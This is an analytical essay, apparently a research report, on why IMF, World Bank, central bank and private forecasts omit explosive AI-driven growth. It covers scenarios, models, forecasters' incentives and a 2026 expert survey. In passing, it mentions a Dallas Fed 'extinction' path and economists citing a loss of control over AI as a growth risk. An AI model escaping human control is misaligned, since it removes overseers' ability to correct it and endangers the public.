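- In the bust, the productivity gains fail to appear on time and American shares fall by 20 percent. World GDP is 1.1 percent below the baseline by 2028, with losses of 1.8 percent in the United States and 1.7 percent in the Asian economies that supply AI hardware.

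The bust would cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, according to *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 1.3 points are a change in one year's growth rate, while the 1.1 percent is a gap in the level of GDP. Both can be correct if output was slightly above the baseline before the crash. The IMF stressed that the bust was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most likely.

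The boom in the IMF's optimistic scenario adds only 0.8 percent to TFP over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu, the best-known pessimist, expects AI to add about as much in total. His estimate for the United States was 0.66 percent over ten years, the lowest in the World Bank's survey.

A scenario measures the gain on top of what the baseline already includes, so the full effect of AI in the boom scenario could be larger. But the scenario's gain is still hard to reconcile with Georgieva's estimate, published the same week, that AI could add about half a point a year to growth. Over a decade, her estimate comes to about 5 percent of GDP, compared with nearly 1 percent in the boom scenario. For both to be right, the October baseline would already have to include about 0.4 points a year from AI. That would be a big change from July, when the IMF assumed no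 separate boost from AI.

### Two sets of scenarios from outside government

Private forecasters' scenarios are no more dramatic, even though these firms don't answer to member governments. The British forecasting firm Oxford Economics models four paths in *The economic impact of AI*. In the central case, AI raises American productivity by around 3.5 percent over ten years. In the "Breakthrough" scenario, with rapid adoption and a flexible labour market, G7 GDP is 8 percent higher by 2060. Spread over 34 years, that is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year. Even if the whole gain came in the first ten years, it would add under 0.8 points a year.

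Official forecasters can often say that their horizon is too short to include transformative AI, but that reason doesn't apply to a scenario that runs for 34 years, to 2060. If G7 growth averaged 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent in just one of those decades, GDP in 2060 would be more than twice as high as otherwise, rather than 8 percent higher.

The Dutch bank Rabobank was interested in a different question, what AI would do to inflation and interest rates. Rabobank's *The economic impact of AI* (2024) sorts the possibilities by whether AI raises productivity and whether it raises spending:

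| | Spending rises strongly | Spending stays weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Productivity rises** | "Goldilocks": a boom, with higher interest rates | "Excess capacity": spare workers and factories, with rate cuts |
| **Little gain in productivity** | "False dawn": a spending boom that mostly raises prices | "Struggling stagnation": inequality, unrest and rate cuts |

Rabobank's economists thought the two scenarios with strong spending more plausible, so they guessed that central banks would have to raise rates. They used a textbook diagram in which AI shifts a line marking the economy's potential growth to the right, and the growth rates on it are only for illustration. They could have shifted the line to 15 percent but had no need to, because interest rates move in the same direction whether potential growth rises by one point or by ten.

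These scenarios look cautious even compared with the views of economists who reject very fast growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent in rich economies "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. The IMF's January forecast for advanced economies was 1.8 percent for 2026. Adding the 1.9 points from the World Bank's transformative scenario gives 3.7 percent, which is still below that baseline.

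### Uncertainty bands

Many institutions also draw a band around their central forecast to show how far off it might be, and they usually base its width on past errors. The Federal Reserve, for instance, uses the average errors that official and private forecasters made over roughly the previous twenty years.

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3 percent next year, and past errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about two-thirds of them were smaller than that. If errors follow a bell curve, growth of 10 percent or more should happen about once in 650,000 forecasts. That probability is almost no evidence about whether AI will cause such growth. It is tiny because growth never came close to 7 points above the forecast in the years that supplied the errors.

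The IMF's method in April was more elaborate but had a similar limit. The IMF estimated the shocks that had pushed growth up or down in past years, then drew from them repeatedly to simulate possible futures. A simulation can draw several good shocks in a row and so produce a better run of growth than any on record, but each shock must be one that has occurred before. The resulting chart of possible world growth up to 2031 has a scale from 0 to 6 percent.

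Even so, the IMF picked years with bad shocks more often than they occurred, so that the band would match a separate assessment of financial risks, and gave special weight to the oil crises of the 1970s. With these adjustments, it put the chance of world growth below 2 percent in 2026 at 25 percent. Forecasters willing to reweight the past like this could also add a shock that has never happened, such as AI raising productivity growth by 5 points a year.

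Institutions would then have to decide how much probability to give very fast growth in the band, which is harder because nobody can measure that probability well. This is a reasonable excuse for leaving very fast growth out of a band, but not for leaving it out of scenarios, which institutions can publish without attaching any probability.

### Models that return to a steady state

For the April scenarios, the IMF used its Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model, in which households, companies and governments in several regions react to one another. Economists start this kind of model on a steady path, with output growing at a constant rate they chose in advance. They then change something, such as share prices, and calculate how the economy moves away from the path and settles down again.

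Many central bank models simplify this calculation by treating every relationship as a straight line near the steady path, usually in logarithms, so that the line links percentage changes. This approximation is accurate for small shocks but not for large ones. In an economy of two equal halves with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, making one half ten times as productive raises output to 1.82 times its old level, but the straight-line approximation gives 3.16 times.

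Fixing capital's share of income at a third can also make a forecast too low. Doubling the number of machines then always adds about 26 percent to output, even in a fully automated economy, where output should double.

A model of this kind can't be trusted when growth is 15 percent a year. It is even less reliable when growth accelerates, because the economy never settles on a steady path. Economists also choose the equations for wages, prices and interest rates to fit ordinary times, so the model's inflation forecast for an economy that doubles every five years would be little better than a guess.

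But the IMF's boom is far below these limits. It adds 0.8 percent to productivity over ten years. Even a gain of 8 percent would come to less than 1 point of TFP growth a year, which is about what Goldman's economists estimated in 2023 and which a standard model can handle. The IMF has also made large changes to other inputs. Its severe war scenario in April assumed that oil would cost twice as much as in its January assumptions, and gas three times as much. Doubling the price of oil changes the whole economy less than doubling productivity would, because oil is a small part of world output, but it is a far more drastic assumption than adding 0.8 percent to productivity over a decade.

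The IMF would need a different model for growth above 10 percent, but with so many economists it could build one. Korinek and colleagues use one set of equations to cover everything from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to growth of 15 percent a year, which they can do because they calculate large changes exactly. Economists at official institutions have also looked at more radical outcomes elsewhere, in an IMF workshop that Barhoumi and colleagues wrote up and in a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

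### Looking for crashes

The worst cases get much more attention than the best ones. Georgieva's October article lists three ways AI could go wrong for the world economy: AI companies could earn less than investors expect, a cyberattack or an incident with an advanced model could damage confidence, and a fall in share prices could spread through companies that have borrowed heavily and invested in one another. She does not give a higher estimate of the benefit alongside her half-point one.

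Other forecasters have also modelled downside scenarios. In December the OECD modelled expensive energy, falling share prices and higher borrowing costs, which together would take about 0.7 percentage points off world growth in 2027, according to *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026). The OECD also estimated that a single serious AI failure in the United States, such as a fault in widely used business software or an attack on infrastructure, could cost between $11 billion and $85 billion. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, modelled a 20 percent fall in American shares and a pause in building data centres, which would cut world GDP by 1.3 percent in the first year.

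There are good practical reasons for this. A bank that runs out of money may need rescuing within days, so someone has to work out beforehand how much it could lose. If growth is much higher than expected, tax revenue rises, debts become easier to repay, and a finance minister has time to decide how to respond. The IMF also lends to countries in trouble. Georgieva said at the October meetings that people might give up on AI if it didn't raise productivity immediately, and that this would become the IMF's problem, according to 凤凰网.

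Very fast growth could also harm many workers, which weakens the argument. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers end up with less than half of national income, and 18 percent of cognitive workers have no job. Most rich countries rely heavily on taxes on wages, and few have unemployment insurance designed for that many office workers at once. Governments would have at least as much to prepare for as in a stock market crash, and some preparations, such as changing what they tax, would take years.

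All three of the World Bank's scenarios raise growth, so an interest in crashes can't explain their upper limit. That limit came only from using a number from the past. At the IMF, the preference for downside cases probably matters more. Neither reason has much to do with what the tools can do, since both institutions could have run a shock several times larger without writing a new equation.

When asked whether the warning signs meant that a crisis was near, Igan replied that the future was too uncertain to say. She said this was why the IMF had three scenarios, and that economists should work out which policies would give the best result in each. By that standard, a scenario in which AI does half of all office work by 2030 would be worth running even if the IMF thought it very unlikely.

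## Official publications that do consider explosive growth

Economists at official institutions have discussed far faster growth than their employers' numerical scenarios include. These discussions appear mostly outside the regular forecasts, in a short article, a magazine, a workshop report, speeches and a box in an annual report.

### The Dallas Fed's singularity chart

The best-known example comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Derr and Wynne, June 2025) says that AI might add to long-standing productivity gains or "drastically alter the economy in relatively short order". Mark Wynne is the bank's associate director of research, and Lillian Derr is a research analyst there.

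Their chart shows American GDP per person since 1870, followed by four possible paths to 2050. One continues the trend of 1.9 percent annual growth. In the ordinary AI case, growth is 2.1 percent a year for a decade. The other two paths show a "singularity", a popular name for the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. GDP per person rises almost vertically in the benign version and drops to zero in the one labelled "extinction".

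In the ordinary case, each American is about $2,900 a year richer by 2050, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. Derr and Wynne took the size of the boost from the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range, which is a fifth of Goldman's central estimate. (Moneywise puts the boost at 0.3 points, although 2.1 minus 1.9 is 0.2; rounding may explain the difference.) Derr and Wynne saw little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme.

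Jack Clark of Anthropic shared the chart, the Financial Times cited it, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a note to clients around it. Reid thought it lacked a path on which AI turns out to be "a damp squib". In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey calls the extreme lines "simply stories with axes", objecting that they don't come from any model or regression.

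Richey is right that nobody can read a growth rate off a hand-drawn line, but the chart's bigger flaw is that it shows no growth rates between 2.1 percent and infinity. Growth of 5 percent a year from 2024 would make income per person in 2050 about twice as high as on the trend path, and 10 percent would make it about seven times as high. Derr and Wynne drew neither path, so a reader who finds the vertical line absurd is left with only the smallest of Goldman's estimates.

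### Korinek's three scenarios in the IMF's magazine

The IMF had published something more specific in December 2023, when its magazine, *Finance & Development*, ran an article by Anton Korinek. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, gave policymakers three scenarios to prepare for:

- business as usual, in which AI automates some mental work and displaced workers move to jobs that are on average more productive;
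- artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, after which machines can do all human work;
- the same within five years.

As in Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome depends partly on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can get. Workers have kept moving to more complex tasks since the Industrial Revolution, which suggests there is no limit, but if the brain is a computing device of finite size, there must be one.

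In both AGI scenarios output grows much faster than in the past. Wages rise at first, while labour is still scarce, then collapse as the economy nears full automation. Korinek's article gives no growth rates, but it draws on his model with Suh, in which growth reaches 18 percent a year. Korinek put the probability of each scenario at more than 10 percent.

Korinek labelled the 20-year scenario, in which machines can do all human work by about 2043, the "baseline". Although the IMF published it, the baseline was his own. The web edition, *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek 2023), carries a notice that articles express their authors' views and not necessarily the Fund's policy.

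Korinek also advised governments to appoint teams of experts to keep updating the probabilities, using AI test results, investment and adoption. He listed productivity statistics last because they would show the effects only eventually. Within a year he updated his own scenarios in slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains government and central bank officials, shortening the fastest path to AGI from five years to between three and five (JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024)).

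### The IMF's workshop on runaway diffusion

The IMF held a two-day workshop with Korinek's research group in December 2025. The second day was a closed exercise for around 50 people, most of them IMF staff. The others came from institutions including the Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Barhoumi and colleagues published the results in April 2026 as IMF Note 2026/002.

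The organisers told the participants to assume that AI would match human experts within five years and, with robots, be able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies and acknowledged that it was much faster than the typical economic forecast. Six small groups then considered what would happen if society adopted the technology slowly or quickly, first with no change in policy and then with governments responding.

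| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Regulation, licensing, public hostility and scarce infrastructure slow it down | Few rules get in the way, AI agents help to spread the technology, and robots build more robots |
| Growth | Rises unevenly, with smaller gains in tightly regulated industries | Rises more, through higher productivity and more investment |
| Jobs | Licences and unions protect older workers; younger ones are more at risk, and some people stop looking for work | Offices and factories shed workers, and many employers come to see people as optional |
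| Taxes and spending | Pressure on budgets builds gradually | Revenue from taxes on wages shrinks while the need for support grows, perhaps enough to require a basic income |
| Banks and investors | Investors lose confidence in 2027, and AI companies that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble | People who lose their jobs default on loans, which hurts banks that lend to consumers |

Barhoumi and colleagues give no growth rate for either path. The omission matters a great deal for runaway diffusion, because robots that build robots allow growth to reach 18 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's model. Participants could have imagined anything from 4 percent to 20 percent and agreed that growth would be "stronger".

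The workshop's conclusion that the tax base would shrink is also uncertain without a growth rate. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled later, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, so total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Revenue from taxing pay would also be about the same, although the people who lost their jobs would have lower incomes. The tax base would shrink only if growth were slower than in that scenario or labour's share fell further.

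The word "baseline" is misleading here too, because the workshop's baseline was the slower of two paths and also assumed AI that could do most human work. Barhoumi and colleagues write that there is "no single 'baseline' AI future" that policymakers can assume, and recommend policies that would work across many futures. They want AI treated as an economy-wide transition rather than a standard technology shock.

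That advice is hard to reconcile with the IMF's main forecast, which needs one central path. The Fund's forecasters could reasonably reply that the workshop explored an assumption without endorsing it. Even so, participants spent a day on the consequences of an event for which the Fund has never published a probability.

### Central bankers on transformative AI

In a February 2026 speech to business economists, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described a "jobless boom" scenario (Barr 2026). AI agents would replace many office workers, while robots and driverless vehicles would take over factory and transport jobs. Layoffs would soar, and a large share of people would eventually become almost unemployable. The gains from "unprecedented economic growth" might go to a small group of owners unless society redesigned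 its safety net.

Barr also described two milder scenarios. In one, AI spreads gradually and productivity grows about as fast as in the late 1990s, or somewhat faster. In the other, AI stalls for lack of data, electricity or capital, and its small boost to productivity fades. He thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption best but did not rule out the extremes. He gave neither a growth rate nor a probability for the boom.

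A few months later the BIS went further, because it had a model. A box in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, begins with the possibility that AI could create ideas by itself and so remove a main limit on long-run growth. The model has workers, who spend most of their income, and owners of capital, who spend less of it. AI can take over a growing share of tasks, and firms decide whether automating the next one will pay. Depending on how far automation can go and how much innovation relies on consumers' spending, the model produces four outcomes:

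- Under business as usual, output keeps growing by 2 percent a year.
- A bounded boost raises the growth rate permanently by a fixed amount, something the BIS says has not happened since the Industrial Revolution.
- With transformative AI, growth keeps accelerating and labour's share of income falls towards zero.
- In a "demand bottleneck", growth first rises and then falls below its old rate.

The last of these is a new argument for slow growth, since it doesn't depend on AI failing at anything. Workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, and firms that expect sales to shrink stop investing in automation. Productivity then stalls even though the technology could raise it further. Korinek and Suh's model gives the opposite result because owners reinvest more than half of output in machines that build more machines, and a shortage of customers doesn't limit growth. Governments could also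 ease the bottleneck by taxing owners and supporting displaced workers, who would then keep spending.

The BIS calls its transformative case "explosive growth", by which it means accelerating growth. Its chart runs to 2060, and the growth scale appears to end at 5 percent. The BIS does not give the scenario a probability. It notes Trammell and Korinek's view that machines are not yet a close enough substitute for labour, so the scenario is a possibility rather than a description of today's economy.

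The head of the BIS, Hernández de Cos (2026), listed "self-reinforcing explosive growth" as one of three long-run possibilities in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech he gave in Mumbai in September. The other two were the bounded boost and the demand bottleneck. Earlier in the speech, he cited the median estimate of half a percentage point a year. He did not say how likely he thought explosive growth was.

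Central banks care about these possibilities partly because of the natural rate of interest, the rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The BIS expects faster productivity growth to raise it, because new machines would earn more. In a keynote for the Bank of England in June 2026, Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, gave a formula for an economy run by machines:

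natural rate = output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

With the values Korinek and Suh used, this is 0.5 − 0.1, or 40 percent a year. The scale on the BIS's chart of the natural rate in 2040 appears to stop at 2 percent. Both institutions have hosted discussions of transformative AI, but the economies described in them are very different.

Central bankers interested in AI don't always consider explosive growth. Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported that AI came up in almost every conversation at the European Central Bank's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, and that officials broadly agreed it could disrupt everything. Days later, in the speech *AI and monetary policy*, Philip Lane (2026), a member of the bank's Executive Board, discussed what AI meant for interest rates. He took as a natural benchmark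 that AI raises productivity permanently, and asked how quickly households would start spending their higher future incomes. That question is sensible for a level effect, but it leaves out accelerating growth.

### Authors, disclaimers and forecasts

The table compares the main exceptions.

| Publication | Author's position | Whose views | Growth rate for the extreme case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
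| Korinek, IMF magazine, 2023 | Outside academic | The author's | None in the article | Over 10 percent for each scenario |
| Derr and Wynne, 2025 | Dallas Fed staff | The authors' | None | None, but "little evidence" for the extremes |
| Barhoumi and colleagues, April 2026 | IMF staff | The authors' | None | None |
| Barr, February 2026 | Federal Reserve governor | One policymaker's | None, only "unprecedented" | None |
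| BIS, June 2026 | The institution | The BIS's, but not necessarily its member central banks' | Accelerating, with no rate in the text | None |
| Korinek, Bank of England, June 2026 | Outside academic, also at the Anthropic Institute | The author's | None, only "rapid" | None |

Disclaimers are routine, and the IMF's cautious research papers carry them too, so they don't show that an institution is embarrassed by an idea. But because of its disclaimer, readers can't take Note 2026/002 as the IMF's opinion. The BIS report has the most institutional weight, since its disclaimer distances it only from the views of the central banks that own the BIS. The July bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, with its median of half a point, expresses only its authors' views, so the explosive scenario has a more official status at the BIS than the modest estimate.

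Much of the discussion of explosive growth in these six publications also comes from one body of research. Korinek wrote the magazine article, helped to organise the IMF workshop and gave the Bank of England keynote, and the BIS box draws on his survey with Trammell. This overlap is no criticism of the research, but it means that the publications are not six separate judgements that explosive growth deserves attention.

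None of this has visibly changed a forecast. The IMF's July and October outlooks, published after the workshop, still left out very fast growth. October's bust scenario does resemble the workshop's story of disappointed investors, but that may be a coincidence, since many people were worried about a crash. Barhoumi and colleagues had suggested that fiscal analysis could include a lasting fall in labour's share of income and that economists should update the AI scenarios regularly.

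Federal Reserve policymakers' median estimate of longer-run growth was still 1.8 percent in December 2025, six months after the Dallas chart. Barr gave his speech later, but the jobless boom he described need not have changed his own forecast either, because policymakers submit only the outcome they think most likely.

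## Whether incentives keep forecasts near the consensus

Economists at the IMF and several central banks have discussed explosive growth in articles, workshop notes and speeches, but their employers' published forecasts leave it out. Perhaps an unusual forecast is bad for an economist's career or for the institution that publishes it. Or perhaps most economists, wherever they work, don't expect very fast growth. A survey published in March 2026 helps tell these explanations apart, because most respondents had no official forecast to defend.

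### Being wrong alone

The usual starting point is a theory about company managers from Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. Employers can't see ability directly, so they judge managers partly by results and partly by whether other managers did the same thing. They compare managers because good ones tend to notice the same true facts, while bad ones respond to noise. A manager who loses money therefore looks less incompetent if others lost it too, since the loss could be bad luck. Copying is rational for the manager, even though it wastes information that would have been useful to everybody else.

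In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would herd only if good managers' information was correlated. In a comment on the paper a decade later, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the same model would herd even without that correlation, except in some degenerate cases. So herding could be more common than the original argument implied.

The theory applies easily to forecasters. Suppose a forecaster can publish either the consensus or a bold forecast of very fast growth. The table uses invented scores for how each outcome affects the forecaster's standing. The last column gives the probability of very fast growth above which the bold forecast has the higher expected score.

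| What the forecaster cares about | Right with everyone | Wrong with everyone | Right alone | Wrong alone | Bold forecast pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being right | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 50 percent |
| Avoiding embarrassment | +1 | −1 | +2 | −5 | 67 percent |
| Publicity | +1 | −1 | +20 | −2 | 12.5 percent |

A forecaster who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of very fast growth will hide that view if avoiding embarrassment matters most to them. But one who thinks the chance is 10 percent will publish the consensus in all three cases, even with no reputation at stake. So herding is needed to explain a central forecast of 2 percent only if many official economists privately think very fast growth is more likely than not. Nothing they have published suggests that they do.

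Data also provide evidence of the publicity motive. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose employers pay them for accuracy and for the attention they attract when they are right. Forecasters who make the same prediction share that attention. If 20 people predict 2.5 percent growth and have a 40 percent chance of being right, each can expect a fiftieth of the attention. If one person predicts 5 percent growth and has a 5 percent chance of being right, that person can expect a twentieth. In the model, forecasters with identical information therefore publish different forecasts.

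Laster and colleagues tested this on about twenty years of US GDP forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly differed from it by a wide margin. Those at independent firms, which gain the most from publicity, differed the most.

In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont used forecasts collected by *Business Week* to study how forecasters change over their careers. As economists became older and better established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. This fits the idea that people with secure reputations risk less by departing from the consensus. It might also help explain why a Federal Reserve governor and the head of the BIS have talked about unprecedented or explosive growth in speeches, though two cases are weak evidence.

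Both studies used forecasts that readers could check within a year or so. A forecaster who estimates AI's effects over ten years may have retired before anyone can score the estimate, so they have less reason to worry about being wrong and more reason to worry about looking foolish when it is published.

### What institutions and banks have at stake

Official bodies have reasons for caution apart from their forecasters' careers, because their forecasts can move markets in a way that a blogger's would not. If a central bank announced that it expected 10 percent growth, investors would expect much higher interest rates, and borrowing could become more expensive the same day.

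The IMF's forecasts also affect how much governments think they can borrow. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP and plans to borrow just enough to hold that ratio steady if the economy grows 4 percent a year. If growth is only 2 percent and the government borrows as planned, its debt will reach 121 percent of GDP after ten years. Growth that beats the forecast causes no comparable problem for the budget, so an honest adviser might lean towards a low forecast.

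Member governments don't necessarily push the IMF to keep its forecasts near the consensus. A finance minister would often like a higher growth forecast, because it makes debt look more affordable. In *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (2008), Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland found signs of political influence in forecasts for 157 countries. The IMF predicted lower inflation for countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations, and for those that owed the Fund more money. If such pressure affected AI estimates, it could easily raise them.

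Review and comparison with earlier forecasts are more likely to hold forecasts down. The IMF's Executive Board discusses each outlook before publication, and journalists report revisions as small as a tenth of a percentage point. An economist could leave a country's forecast at 2 percent without explanation, but to raise it to 10 percent they would have to persuade colleagues, reviewers and the country's own officials, and then explain what had changed since the last edition.

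Banks have commercial reasons both to stay near the consensus and to depart from it. Clients may stop reading an economist whose forecasts seem wild, but a forecast identical to everyone else's is of little use to them. Banks also earn fees by arranging share sales and loans for technology companies, which gives them a reason to be enthusiastic about AI. In 2003 ten Wall Street firms, including Goldman Sachs, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that investment banking business had influenced their share analysts' research. That case concerned recommendations of particular companies, not GDP forecasts.

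Consultancies that advise companies on AI have a similar interest. In a table of AI forecasts, the Swiss fund manager Pictet Asset Management labels estimates by McKinsey and PwC "sell side", a term for firms that sell research or securities to investors. But the estimates don't show a consistent upward bias. The table lists 0.5 and 3.4 percent for McKinsey, depending on adoption, and 0.6 percent for PwC's 2017 estimate.

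Goldman's record is mixed too. Its 2023 study has the highest central estimate of any bank or institution covered here, as we would expect if the bank's interest in AI deals influenced its research. But its economists put only a fraction of that estimate into the bank's growth forecast. In March 2026 its analysts also reported no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, a finding that a bank that wanted only to promote AI would probably not have published.

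### A survey of people with less to lose

If incentives hold official forecasts down, people outside these institutions should give higher numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. Superforecasters are people with a record of exceptional accuracy, most of them drawn from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the project. Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have both worked on models of explosive growth, were co-authors, so this wasn't a study by sceptics.

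The survey's final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for well-argued answers, but not for accurate or unusual forecasts. They published the written arguments with each person identified only by group, so people risked little embarrassment by giving an odd answer.

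Respondents first judged which of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories, with human assistants, quickly improve things like solar cells | AI researchers do years of work in months or days |
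| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Prize-quality novels |
| Robots at home | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |
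| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9 percent safer than human drivers |

An ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a professional and cost no more than a professional's 2025 pay. The descriptions covered only what AI could do, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use.

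Respondents then forecast average US growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049. They gave one forecast that took everything into account and others that each assumed a particular scenario. The table combines AI company staff with policy researchers, as the paper does in most of its results. Growth rates are medians, in percent a year. Respondents also gave a low forecast, which they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high forecast, which they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The ranges in brackets run from the median low forecast to the median high forecast.

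| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of slow progress | 38.6 percent | 38.1 percent | 45.0 percent | 40.8 percent |
| Average probability of moderate progress | 47.4 percent | 45.9 percent | 42.4 percent | 41.0 percent |
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14.0 percent | 16.1 percent | 12.6 percent | 18.1 percent |
| Growth, 2025–29 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
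| Growth, 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.7 (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) |
| Growth, 2045–49 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) |

No group's median growth forecast comes near 10 percent, even assuming that AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work by 2030. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts with baselines from government agencies and private forecasters, which they say are typically 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The two projections they plot for the late 2040s are lower, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists were more optimistic than the institutions, but by less than a percentage point.

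### What the medians hide

Individual answers varied much more than the medians. Assuming rapid AI progress, about a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent growth or more in the late 2040s. Even without that assumption, about a quarter of them gave growth that high at least a one in ten chance. Some answers were far above 10 percent, but Karger and colleagues capped extreme values at that level when they combined the forecasts.

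Economists were more sceptical, but they didn't rule out very fast growth. About a quarter of them gave it at least a 10 percent chance in the late 2040s if progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' answers into a single distribution, in which growth has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 8.4 percent in that scenario, so the chance of it exceeding 10 percent must be lower. Since economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, that scenario adds less than 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of very fast growth in the late 2040s.

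Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey and wrote *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), has elsewhere forecast much faster growth, of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The survey's median doesn't show such a view, because an answer of 30 percent affects it no more than an answer of 5 percent.

Economists were also less certain when they assumed rapid progress. The standard deviation of their combined forecasts for 2025 to 2029 was 1.4 points with slow or moderate progress and 2.0 points with rapid progress. Some of the extra uncertainty was about lower growth. Economists mentioned war, social unrest and a loss of control over AI as possible causes, and one thought that a catastrophe could reduce growth to zero.

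### How much sincere belief explains

The AI experts' answers are the best evidence against explaining forecasts by incentives alone. AI companies benefit when people expect a lot from AI, so their staff have a reason to give high forecasts. Yet the experts' median forecast for the next few years was the same as the economists'. The evidence would be stronger if the paper reported company staff separately, since nearly half the group worked on policy. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and people willing to spend eight hours on it may not be typical.

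The economists weren't all outsiders either, because the study's definition included those in government and at bodies like the IMF. Karger and colleagues don't report these economists' answers separately. But their presence can't explain why superforecasters and the public gave almost the same central forecast.

The economists also gave reasons much like the official ones. Karger and colleagues report that the economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, an ageing population, and trade wars. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10 percent because none ever has. Those with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs. One economist who forecast 4 percent growth expected AI to lift growth about two percentage points above its current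 rate by 2030, despite the drag from demographic decline, climate change and geopolitical instability.

The economists' answers about adoption are roughly consistent with their answers about growth. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030 if progress was rapid and 8 percent if it was slow. Under the task-based formula, with Acemoglu's 27 percent saving on labour and a labour share of 60 percent, the extra 16 points imply about half a percentage point more TFP growth a year. The economists expected a full point more in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. So they don't seem to have lowered their growth forecasts below what their adoption forecasts imply, although hours that AI replaces entirely wouldn't count as assisted.

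A sincere forecast can still be poorly considered. Karger and colleagues displayed a chart of past growth next to their survey question, and they acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much. The survey by Korinek and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. It asked Americans what they expected from AI, and the growth calculated from their answers had a median of 5.3 percent in 2030, more than twice what the public forecast when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. Part of the difference comes from the assumptions in Korinek's model, but people may also fail to work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy.

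### What incentives might still explain

The official baselines are about half a percentage point below the economists' median forecast, a gap as large as the boost Georgieva expects AI to give world growth. They are almost the same as the economists' median forecast for slow AI progress, 2.0 percent, but the economists put most of their probability on faster progress. Incentives could explain the gap, but so could forecasting methods, since the IMF's July forecast included no separate productivity boost from AI. The gap may also have narrowed, because the IMF has since raised its US growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 to 2.3 percent.

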